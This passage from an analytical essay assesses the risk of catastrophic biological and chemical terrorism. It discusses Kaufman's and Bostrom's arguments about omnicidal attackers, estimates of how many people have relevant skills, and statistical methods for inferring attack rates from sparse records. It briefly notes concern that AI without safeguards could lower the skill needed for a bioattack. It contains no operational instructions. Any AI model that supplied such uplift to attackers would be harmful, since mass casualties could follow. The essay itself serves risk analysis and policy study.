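Some people attribute the low number of attacks to a scarcity of attackers and others to controls, but both groups reason from past attacks. Those who think this record understates the danger worry mainly about biological attacks. Unlike a bomb or a poison, a contagious disease passes from one victim to the next, so even a small release could in principle cause a pandemic.

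*Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (Kaufman 2023) makes this argument most directly. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, concedes that past attacks have been small. The deadliest terrorist attack, in September 2001, killed about 3,000 people. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group that he counts, the anthrax letters of the same year, killed five. But he thinks the world is heading for a time when one such attack could kill everyone.

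One reason is that creating a catastrophic pandemic takes less and less knowledge, talent and money. Kaufman expects AI models without safeguards to speed this up, and he notes that the number of graduate students with the necessary skill was already growing without AI.

Most terrorists want something from the survivors, such as fear, concessions or recruits. The more original part of Kaufman's argument is about people who believe the planet would be better off without humans, either for the sake of animals and ecosystems or because they want to end suffering. They would have no use for a small attack, which would cause suffering without bringing their goal any closer. They would therefore be missing from every database of past attacks, however many of them there are.

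If Kaufman is right, people's inclination to attack depends partly on how much harm the available weapons can do, and it could rise sharply once a weapon became destructive enough. The rarity of attacks with cars and knives does not refute this, because a person who wants humanity to end gains nothing by driving into a crowd. But the claim is hard to check, since the only evidence is what people have said, planned or tried to obtain.

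Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries about people who already want to kill but lack the skill. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that most individual attackers are disturbed people, and that the unskilled ones might gain most from AI that made mass killing easier. Kaufman's attackers, by contrast, may already have the skill but lack a weapon that serves their aim.

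### How the number of capable people changes the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and governing itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

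Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of people would then each destroy at least one city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

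The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that one capable person in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack in a given year. If *q* is that inclination and *N* is the number of capable people, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years is

**1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ᴺ**

| Capable people | Expected attempts per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 per cent |
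| 30,000 | 0.03 | 26 per cent |
| 1 million | 1 | Over 99.99 per cent |
| 100 million | 100 | Practically certain |

If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the risk from a thousand people is negligible, at about one attempt in a thousand years. A hundred million people would make about two attempts a week, and even if 99 in 100 of those failed, one would succeed every year on average.

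The number of attempts a society can survive depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two weapons, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon were a single bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If it were a disease that could kill billions from one release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one success by one group would be enough.

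Estimates of how many people are capable today vary widely. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the skill and access to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, with more in industry, and the other estimated 40 to 70.

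Having few people with the skill to carry out an attack means less danger now, but it also makes the lack of past attacks less informative. If 30,000 people had the skill for ten years and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of no attempt at all. With 70 people, the chance would be 99.9 per cent. The restraint of so few people is very weak evidence of how a hundred million would behave.

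The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest number in the calculation. Bostrom writes that his conclusion "almost follows from the law of large numbers", but that law doesn't give the share of people who would attack, which he has to assume is "small but appreciable". Dividing Nowrasteh's four terrorist killers a year by some 200 million American adults gives a rough comparison of one in 50 million. At that rate, a hundred million capable people would include two attackers a year instead of a hundred. Nowrasteh's count leaves out failed attempts, mass murderers without a political motive and anyone who is waiting for a deadlier weapon, but the comparison still shows how much the result depends on the assumed share. A country could live with two attackers a year if each killed five people, but it would be a catastrophe if each could kill millions.

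### Whether extreme aims and skill meet

Multiplying the number of capable people by the general population's inclination to attack assumes that skilled people are as likely to attack as anyone else. Critics doubt this. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do so with biological weapons. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in its modern history.

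Kaufman suspects that the wish for a world without humans, though uncommon, is disproportionately common among engineering-minded people who trust moral calculations. He expects some people with this wish to be capable and careful enough to work in secret for years. He offers no figures for this, though it is the step in his argument that most needs evidence.

The anthrax letters don't fit the profile of either an unskilled attacker or a lone idealist very well. In a discussion of an essay by the philosopher David Thorstad, the gene technologist Peeter Laas pointed out that the strain in the letters came from a US Army laboratory that studied such diseases, and concluded that distributing dangerous agents among laboratories to develop countermeasures adds to the danger. Rules that keep the public away from pathogens do little to stop someone who works with them, so vetting and supervising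 laboratory staff may matter more than restricting outsiders.

Laboratory practitioners have another reason for doubt. Several with decades of experience told Olvera that they consider diseases bad weapons as well as difficult ones. An attacker cannot time or aim a contagious disease, or easily protect their own side from it. For almost any practical goal, a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. This explains well why ordinary terrorists avoid biology, but someone who wants to kill everyone does not need to aim. Olvera accepts that new kinds of attackers could emerge.

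A small academic literature studies the people who might use dangerous technologies to end civilisation. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that scholars had described the technologies at length while neglecting these people. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, identified three sets of ideas that might lead a group to seek extinction or global collapse. Some groups believe that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists want to save the rest of nature from humans. A strict form of negative utilitarianism, which judges actions only by how much suffering they prevent, could also favour ending human life, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it as its platform.

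Few known groups have wanted to destroy humanity. The Irregular Warfare Initiative describes RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that wanted to do so and then repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, but scholars disagree about what it wanted. Kallenborn and Ackerman say it hoped to set off an apocalyptic war. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, rejects the common claim that it sought to destroy humanity. If he is right, Aum cannot be counted among the few groups that had both this aim and real scientific resources.

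Kallenborn and Ackerman agree with Bostrom that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will want to end the world. They are less worried because one person alone would find it much harder to succeed than a group would. A group needs members who share the aim, and few ideologies can persuade several people to seek everyone's death, including their own. Schelling's point about secret organisations also applies, since anyone the plotters approach might go to the police. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that extremists' ambitions have vastly exceeded their capabilities and that the likelihood of terrorists causing harm on this scale is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term".

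Their reassurance would weaken if technology let one person do what now takes a group. They acknowledge that advances in biology lower the skill required and that AI might lower it further. Transformer quotes Amodei's fear that AI will give expertise to people who are "malicious (but otherwise average)". Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI would be more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same help.

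### What the estimates rest on

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* points out that no event has ever killed five billion people, so nobody can determine the rate of such events from past frequencies.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried to estimate the risk in other ways. They had data on ordinary attacks, which included 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014, or about one of each a year. They used several rough methods to estimate the risk of human extinction.

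| Method | Chance of extinction in a century |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants about engineered pandemics | 1 in 50 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from terrorist attacks | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from wars | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest figure, from an informal survey in 2008, is 12,500 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that the survey answers were probably unreliable. For the research row, they took a published range for the chance that laboratory work would start a pandemic, scaled it up, and made what they call a "somewhat arbitrary" assumption that one such pandemic in 10,000 would threaten humanity's existence.

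The estimate in the terrorism row depends on a heavy tail, a distribution in which a few very large events account for much of the total harm. From the pattern of past attacks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated a 14-in-a-million chance that an attack kills more than five billion people. They then assumed that one attack occurs each year and that one in ten attacks of that size would lead to extinction. But their formula applies to attacks that kill at least one person, and only two of the 66 incidents in their data killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would lower the estimate more than tenfold.

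Millett and Snyder-Beattie present all these numbers as first guesses, and they argue that the uncertainty is not reassuring, because when an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be much further above it than below it. They add that models built on history leave out the spread of biotechnology, the change that worries them most. Their figure for terrorism extends the pattern of past attacks, which Kaufman expects to break, so it cannot test his argument.

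Even the lowest estimates of risk can justify large spending if the potential loss is big enough. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted about 10 million billion years of future life at stake and assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction by 1 per cent. On those assumptions, the spending would cost at most $1,600 per year of life saved, compared with at least $250,000 for reducing biological attacks of the sizes seen so far. Discounting future benefits by 1 to 5 per cent a year raised the cost under their more conservative methods to between $110,000 and $16 million. At those costs, ordinary health care would be a better use of the money by their own benchmark of $100,000 per year of life saved.

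Other estimates are no firmer. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Thorstad reviewed Ord's published case and found mostly familiar facts about laboratory accidents and old weapons programmes, with little to connect them to that number. Steven Byrnes replied that Thorstad was asking for data that nobody could have yet, because the risk depends partly on what amateurs will be able to do in 2085.

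Byrnes is right that direct evidence is impossible, but that doesn't make 1 in 30 a better guess than 1 in 30,000. In a forecasting tournament that both sides cite, specialists put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.01 per cent. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about such risks is common. Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical also has little support. One commenter traced it to two papers with seven authors and a panel of four.

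### How much the argument would justify

If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability can seem to justify any restriction. To show where this could lead, Bostrom's thought experiment imagines that after a few cities were destroyed, governments would confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informants, police raids and continuous monitoring. In the real world, he argues, a general defence against technologies of this kind would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the technology existed. He treats this as a consideration to weigh, not a recommendation.

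In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Kallenborn and Ackerman worry that states could use the fear of human extinction as cover for brutality. They also describe how a sincere response could backfire if, after a limited biological attack, governments restricted research so severely that scientists lacked the tools to fight a natural pandemic.

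Defenders can answer that the argument doesn't depend on sweeping controls. Bostrom suggests narrower measures for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Kaufman also wants suppliers to screen orders and customers, but three of his six proposals restrict nobody: earlier detection of new diseases, better protective equipment and faster evaluation of vaccines. Snyder-Beattie later told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that if equipment that blocks airborne infection cost $10 and lasted 20 years, a government could protect each person for 50 cents a year. A stockpile of this equipment would also help in a natural pandemic, so its value does not depend on how many people want to attack.

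The argument is much stronger for some materials than for others. An explosive or an industrial poison can kill many people, but it does not reproduce, so one cannot argue from five deaths to the possibility of billions. The possibility of a catastrophic pandemic is a reason for strict rules on dangerous pathogens and on the specialised services that could produce them, which relatively few people use, but it is not a new reason to require a licence for garden chemicals.

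## What can be inferred from few or no attacks

Most countries have seen few or no attacks with hazardous materials, and each of the three views has to account for that record. Statistics can show which attack rates such a record rules out, and how long a government would have to wait to learn whether a rule works. Statistics alone will not settle which view is right.

### What a quiet record rules out

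The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. Suppose that attacks happen at an average rate of *r* a year. Divide each year into *n* intervals, so short that each has a chance of *r/n* of containing an attack. The chance that *T* years pass without any attack is (1 − r/n)ⁿᵀ, which approaches e⁻ʳᵀ as the intervals shrink (*e* is about 2.718). More generally, the chance of exactly *k* attacks in *T* years is

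**(rT)ᵏ e⁻ʳᵀ / k!**

A country that averages one attack a decade has a 37 per cent chance of going one decade without an attack, a 14 per cent chance of going two, and a 5 per cent chance of going three.

That last figure is the basis of the rule of three. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce a record as quiet as the real one less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e⁻ʳᵀ equal to 0.05 gives *rT* = 2.996, or about 3, so the highest rate that survives is

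**r = 3/T**

After 30 years without an attack, any rate up to 0.1 a year, or one attack a decade, is still plausible. This upper limit is three divided by the number of years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same formula to surgeons, with patients in place of years. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can rule out only risks above 1 in 100.

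Mueller's point about the five quiet years before September 2001 looks weak by this standard, since five years without an attack cannot exclude a rate of one every 20 months. The absence of nuclear attacks in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2018 is also limited reassurance, because a worldwide rate of one every 16 years is still plausible on the count alone. The difficulty of getting such weapons is a better reason to think the rate is lower.

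A government can infer only a little more from a few attacks than from none. The table uses the standard limits, which tend to be a little wider than necessary. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (Maxwell, 2011) describes them. Each limit is set at 95 per cent, as in the rule of three.

| Attacks in 30 years | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | One in 10 years |
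| 1 | One in 585 years | One in 6 years |
| 2 | One in 84 years | One in 5 years |
| 3 | One in 37 years | One in 4 years |
| 5 | One in 15 years | One in 3 years |

With one attack on record, the highest plausible rate is more than 90 times the lowest. Two officials' estimates of the danger could differ by that much without either contradicting the evidence.

The upper limit depends only on how long someone has been counting, so it is not an estimate, though people sometimes treat it as one. A country that started keeping records three years ago and has had no attacks since gets a limit of one attack a year, however safe it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that the rule can likewise make side effects that nobody saw in trials look more common than they are.

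*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule's exaggeration grows when someone adds limits together. Suppose that a country has had no attacks in 30 years with any of ten chemicals. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.1 attacks a year for each chemical, and these limits add up to one attack a year. But applying the rule once to all ten chemicals together gives a limit of 0.1 a year, because there were no attacks with any of them. A ministry that assessed each chemical separately and added up the results would overstate the limit tenfold.

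### Estimates that start from a prior

A government setting a budget needs a best estimate of the attack rate as well as a limit on it. Dividing attacks by years gives a rate of zero for any country with no recorded attacks, which is hard to believe if the material is dangerous and widely sold. Bayesian methods avoid this by starting from a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the record, and updating it with the data.

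Meteor observers have the same difficulty when they watch the sky for a few minutes and see nothing. In *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference*, Barentsen, Arlt and Fröhlich (2011) compared three priors that are meant to express no particular opinion about the rate. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, the estimate after seeing *n* meteors in time *T* is (*n* + 1)/*T*. If a rate's plausibility is inversely proportional to its size, the estimate is *n*/*T*, which is zero when no meteors are seen. They preferred a compromise named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives (*n* + 0.5)/*T*. The choice of prior hardly affects the estimate when observers have seen hundreds of meteors, but it determines the estimate when they have seen none.

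A prior can also carry real information. In the most convenient version, it works like an earlier record of *a* attacks in *b* years, and the updated estimate is

**(a + n) / (b + T)**

The table applies this to a country that has had no attacks in 30 years. The last two rows describe officials who began with opposite opinions, with each opinion given the same weight as a record containing one attack.

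| Starting assumption | Estimated rate after 30 quiet years | Chance of an attack in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible | One in 30 years | 25 per cent |
| Jeffreys prior | One in 60 years | 13 per cent |
| About one attack in 10 years | One in 40 years | 20 per cent |
| About one attack in 1,000 years | One in 1,030 years | 1 per cent |

After 30 years without an attack, the first official expects a quarter as many attacks as before. The second official's estimate has barely changed, because someone who expects one attack in a thousand years is not surprised by 30 years without one. Their estimates began a hundredfold apart and are still 26-fold apart. In practice, much of the dispute between the three views is about priors. Someone who thinks few people want to attack starts near the bottom row, and another 30 years without an attack would not bring the other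 side much closer.

It helps to base the prior on something other than opinion. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) estimates how often power stations and cables suddenly disconnect from an electricity grid, using four years of incident reports. Many of them had no recorded failures, and a rate of zero would have dropped them from the risk calculation. The method therefore gives each one a prior based on its type of technology. The estimate depends mostly on the data for a cable with 53 recorded failures, and mostly on the prior for wind farms with none. A government could similarly base a prior on attack rates in comparable countries, but it would have to decide which countries are comparable.

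*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues against choosing a vague prior and a high upper limit just to be safe, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice and cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. For example, a rule that looks worthwhile at the upper limit of 0.1 attacks a year may look wasteful at every rate an official believes plausible. The paper's advice is to be more "candid than conservative", which here means stating the prior openly and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision.

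### How long it takes to see whether a control works

Suppose we know that a country would average one attack a decade without a certain rule. The government introduces the rule and wants to find out whether it has halved the rate. Under a one-sided 5 per cent test, the government will claim success only if the number of attacks is so low that a count that low or lower would occur at most 5 per cent of the time if the rule had no effect. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real effect, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 per cent.

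If a rule has no effect, there will be three attacks on average in 30 years, and only a count of zero is low enough to pass the test. If the rule halves the rate, the average is 1.5 attacks, and the chance of zero is only 22 per cent. The government would therefore have a 78 per cent chance of failing to detect the effect after 30 years.

| Years of watching | Attacks expected if the rule does nothing | Highest count that passes the test | Chance of detecting a halving |
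|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 22 per cent |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 29 per cent |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 44 per cent |
| 150 | 15 | 8 | 66 per cent |
| 195 | 19.5 | 12 | 81 per cent |

It takes about 195 years to reach the usual standard if the government knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the old rate from its own records, it needs roughly 360 years of data before the rule and another 360 after it. Even for a rule that stops nine attacks in ten, it takes about 48 years to show an effect against a known rate of one attack a decade. A finding of "no significant effect" after 20 years is therefore almost no evidence that a control has failed.

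A useless rule can just as easily get credit for a fall in attacks. Governments tend to act after a run of attacks, and such runs usually end by themselves. A country that averages one attack a decade has two or more in about a quarter of its decades. If it adopts a rule after one of these decades and the rule does nothing, there is still a 74 per cent chance that the next decade will have fewer than two attacks, so anyone who compares only those two decades will probably see an improvement.

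Researchers can get evidence sooner by pooling countries. Twenty countries that each average one attack a decade provide 200 country-years of data in ten years. Pooling works only if the rule has a similar effect in each country and no single war or movement drives the attacks in all of them. Counting something more common, such as attempts or suspicious purchases, also helps if it rises and falls with attacks. A rule is easier to test where attacks were frequent before it took effect, as mass shootings were in Australia before 1996.

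A government that relaxes a rule can quickly detect a large increase in attacks, but may never detect a small one. In country B in the earlier example, abolishing the licence raises the rate from one attack a decade to one a year. Two attacks within three years would be convincing evidence of a change, and the chance of seeing at least two is 80 per cent. In country A, where abolition adds one attack a century, it would take more than 6,000 years to detect the difference. The ability to detect large increases quickly is some argument for cautious trials of looser rules on ordinary poisons, because a government could reverse a mistake after a few attacks. It does not support such trials for a material that could cause a catastrophe the first time it was used in an attack.

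### Which attacks to count

These calculations assume an agreed definition of an attack. The set of past cases used to calculate a base rate is called the reference class, and there is usually more than one reasonable choice.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) gives the number of deadly terrorist attacks worldwide in two databases. The main one it uses, from RAND and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, has 13,274 in the 40 years to 2007, or 332 a year. The Global Terrorism Database has 38,255 in 38 years, or 1,007 a year. This rate is three times as high, partly because the database defines terrorism more broadly and includes some genocidal and criminal violence, such as a massacre of 1,180 people in Rwanda in 1994.

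The choice matters as much for hazardous materials. Binder's count of CBRN attacks and attempts averages 8.1 a year worldwide, or 4.6 without the insurgencies. If a country has 1 per cent of the world's population and an average share of the risk, the first figure implies an attack or attempt every 12 years, and the second implies one every 22 years. A peaceful country would do better to use the second. But it might also want to exclude poorer countries, those with weaker policing, or materials it does not sell. Each exclusion makes the remaining cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, until the country has only its own record, which may contain no attacks.

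Forecasters can sometimes use both the narrow class and the wider one. The National Academies' workshop report *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) describes a talk by Orlitsky on predicting terrorist events across some 12,000 cities. For cities with few or no events in a given year, the forecasters drew on data from the year before, and their predictions tracked the actual numbers well. Such forecasts are more useful for estimating how many of the cities will be attacked than for predicting whether a particular city will be.

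### When the rate itself changes

The Poisson model also assumes a constant rate, but rates of human violence rarely stay constant. Several statisticians raised this problem in replies to Clauset and Woodard, published in 2013 under the shared title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. White (2013) gives the simplest example, the assassination of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864, with no assassinations on record, would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who extrapolated from the previous 40 years would have expected five more in the twentieth century, but there was one.

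The rule of three would have helped the first forecaster. Seventy-five years without an assassination are compatible with a rate of one every 25 years, and at that rate, three in the next 37 years would have been more than expected but not very surprising. The rule would not have helped the second forecaster, whose data were accurate but came from an unusually violent period.

The rate of terrorist attacks can change greatly within a few years. Clauset and Woodard found 180 deadly attacks worldwide in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, a twentyfold rise that came largely from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gill (2013) argued that the data probably cover two or more distinct eras. Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA faded, while terrorism in Eastern Europe, almost unknown before the Soviet Union collapsed, began to appear afterward. Gill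 suggested updating estimates as new data arrive, using each period's result as the prior for the next.

If conditions have changed, the older years in a record without attacks are poor evidence of the current attack rate. Suppose a country has had no attacks in 30 years, but only the last ten of those years had conditions like today's. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.3 attacks a year instead of 0.1. Cheap online sales or easier access to expertise could make older years unrepresentative for a particular chemical or pathogen.

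Attacks also come in clusters. One attack can raise the chance of others for weeks or months (Mohler, 2013). Five attacks by imitators of a single event provide less information about the long-run rate than five unrelated ones, so limits based on the Poisson model will be too narrow. Clustering also makes long quiet spells more common than the model predicts, so they are weaker evidence of safety.

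### How the size of attacks affects the average

So far each attack has counted the same, however many people it killed. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied how the size of attacks varies, using more than 28,000 incidents between 1968 and 2006. The 9,101 attacks that killed somebody caused about four deaths each on average, but the largest killed 2,749 people.

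Clauset and colleagues found that the larger attacks follow a power law, in which the frequency of attacks of size *x* is proportional to x⁻ᵅ. For deaths, the exponent α was about 2.4, so attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than those that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are another 25 times rarer. This decline is steep, but slower than for most familiar quantities. As they illustrate, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as their actual heights, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

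Many people regarded the attacks of September 2001 as a freak event that no earlier data could have foreshadowed. Clauset and Woodard tested this by removing the New York attack from the data and estimating, from the remaining ones, how likely it was that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more. A simplified version of their calculation runs as follows:

1. In the 40 years, 994 attacks killed at least ten people.
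2. Under a power law with an exponent of 2.4, the chance that such an attack kills at least 2,749 is (10/2,749)¹·⁴, or about 1 in 2,600.
3. The expected number of attacks that large is 994/2,600, or about 0.38.
4. By the Poisson formula, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·³⁸, or about 32 per cent.

The full method refitted the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data and also tried two curves whose tails thin out faster. The estimates ranged from 11 to 35 per cent. The highest came from a model in which the start of the tail was estimated from the data, and it had a 90 per cent interval from 18 to 67 per cent. Data from the Global Terrorism Database gave an estimate of 53 per cent. An attack on that scale was therefore not certain, but it was consistent with the pattern of other attacks, even though the next largest in the main database killed only about 500 people. Data from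 before September 2001 gave similar results, so an analyst could in principle have seen the danger in advance.

This matters for base rates because the average in a heavy-tailed record is usually too low. Suppose that 999 attacks in 1,000 kill one person and the other kills 10,000. The true average is about 11 deaths. A country's record of 100 attacks has a 90 per cent chance of containing no large attack, in which case its average is one death, an eleventh of the true figure. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the average is 100 or more. These errors cancel out over all possible records, but a country has only its own record to estimate from.

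The sizes of real attacks follow a smoother curve, but the same problem arises. With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill more than 500 people make up only one in 240 of those that kill at least ten, but they account for about a fifth of the expected deaths. An average calculated from a record with none of these larger attacks will therefore be too low by about a fifth.

The gap can be larger for wars. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Deaths per conflict had such a heavy tail that a simple fit implied an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. After adding that limit to the model, they estimated that the true average was at least 1.5 times the observed one. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), puts it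 at three times or more. The correction depends on the shape of the tail, where there are almost no data, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

Chemical and biological attacks are an extreme case. Clauset and colleagues had data on only 19 that hurt anyone, and these killed or injured an average of 274 people. The Tokyo subway attack accounts for 5,012 of the recorded casualties, a figure they describe as too high, and without it the average falls to 11. Nobody can say which average better describes the next attack. The power law they fitted to the casualty counts had an exponent of 1.5. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average, so the observed average would tend to keep rising as more attacks were recorded, until the physical limit on how many people one attack can harm stopped it.

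### Whether the pattern extends to new weapons

Clauset and Woodard used the curve for past attacks to estimate the chance of a much worse one in the decade from 2012 to 2021, under three assumptions about how common terrorism would be.

| Deadly attacks a year worldwide | Chance of at least one that kills 2,749 or more |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4 to 12 per cent |
| 2,000 | 19 to 46 per cent |
| 10,000 | 64 to 94 per cent |

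Mohler observed that the enormous range comes less from the choice of curve than from uncertainty about the number of attacks. His model of the changing rate supported the middle scenario. Even in that scenario, a decade without such an attack is more likely than not, so seeing none would do little to test the forecast.

The stated margins of error may also be too small. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. The 90 per cent intervals contained it about 90 per cent of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64 and 71 per cent of the time in the other two.

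Mohler's deeper objection is that the curve does not account for how many people a weapon can kill. With an exponent of 2.4, there is a 5 per cent chance that the largest of 994 attacks kills more than about 12,000 people. He asked whether a knife or a gun could ever kill that many. If not, the power law must fail somewhere for those weapons, and data on small attacks will not show where. He then looked at explosives, for which Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37 per cent chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York. Their curve fitted the 40 to 50 largest bombings poorly. A curve with a separate slope for bombings that killed more than 80 people lowered the estimate to about 4 per cent, though Mohler conceded that the sample may be too small for fitting a tail.

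Clauset and colleagues found that power laws fitted all six of their weapon categories, and that the overall pattern held through four decades of political and technical change. This is good evidence that heavy tails are common in terrorism. But the exponents ranged from 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons to 2.6 for knives. A tenfold larger attack is about three times rarer with an exponent of 1.5 and 40 times rarer with an exponent of 2.6. Attacks with a new weapon may also follow a power law, but the exponent, which determines how likely a catastrophe is, can't be carried over from other weapons.

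It also matters how far an estimate extrapolates beyond its data. Clauset and Woodard extrapolated from attacks that killed up to 500 people to one that killed 2,749, using nearly a thousand cases in the tail. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from biological attacks that killed a handful of people at most to one that kills five billion. A curve fitted to such small attacks contains no information about whether a pathogen can spread from person to person or how well vaccines would work against it. Biologists and doctors have to supply that information, which could show that the true risk is far above or far below the extrapolated figure.

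Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2.3 per cent chance, with an interval from zero to 8.5 per cent, that a chemical or biological attack would kill at least 2,749 people between 1968 and 2007. They urged "strong caution" in treating such historical figures as forecasts. They also noted that their data contain only attacks that happened, so every estimate depends on the prevention efforts in place at the time.

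## Whether attackers lack the will or the means

A low count of attacks can mean that few people want to attack, or that most who want to cannot. Where almost everyone has the means, as with knives and cars, differences in attack rates mostly reflect differences in will. If a group clearly wants to attack and has money to spend, its failures are evidence that the means are hard to get or use.

### How often people act on violent beliefs

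The researcher Rose Hadshar used the Global Terrorism Database to calculate average rates of terrorist attacks for 2010 to 2019. There was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and about one for every 3 million in Western countries.

The rates differ far more between groups. People in Northern Ireland who call themselves nationalists carried out about 60 attacks a year per million members. Northern Irish unionists, and British and American Muslims with radical views, carried out a few tens per million. British and American vegans carried out fewer than one, and environmentalists in both countries fewer than 0.1. The highest rate is more than 600 times the lowest. Access to simple weapons varies much less, so most of the difference must come from will, or from organisations that turn will into action. The figures are rough because Hadshar had to estimate the size of many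 groups from single polls.

Even in groups with high attack rates, nearly all members commit no attack. A rate of 20 attacks per million means one attack a year for every 50,000 members. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI policy institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated how often people who endorse an extreme view act on it.

| People who hold the view | Estimated number | Lesser step, per year | Terrorist attack or killing, per year |
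|---|---|---|---|
| US Muslims who say suicide bombing can be justified | 185,000 | 1 in 6,000 joins a foreign jihadist group | 1 in 115,000 |
| US right-wingers who say political murder can be justified | 450,000 | 1 in 22,000 attacks or plots to | 1 in 650,000 |
| UK environmentalists who accept riot or damage to property | 455,000 | 1 in 800 faces charges over a protest | 1 in 4.6 million |

Jenkins's estimate for American jihadist sympathisers is one in 2,400 over nearly 16 years, or about one in 38,000 a year. This is between the two rates in the top row.

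Some of these people did not mean what they told the pollster, since they could express a violent opinion without consequence. Others meant it but will not risk prison or death for it. In each row, far more people took the lesser step than killed anyone. Killing requires no rare equipment, so the drop is mostly due to a lack of will.

These rates cover attacks of every kind. One attack per 700,000 people comes to more than 10,000 a year worldwide. Chemical attacks numbered about 25 a year for much of that decade, or roughly one in 400. A shortage of willing people explains why there are not millions of attacks, but not why attackers so rarely use hazardous materials. They may prefer bombs and guns, or they may be unable to use anything else.

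### What recorded plotters could do

START's records suggest that most attackers have little skill. Binder concludes that non-state attackers, including those who succeeded, generally lack significant chemical or biological experience. Sophisticated biological work is extremely rare in the data, and the known cases are crimes involving insiders. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt has used a toxin rather than a living organism.

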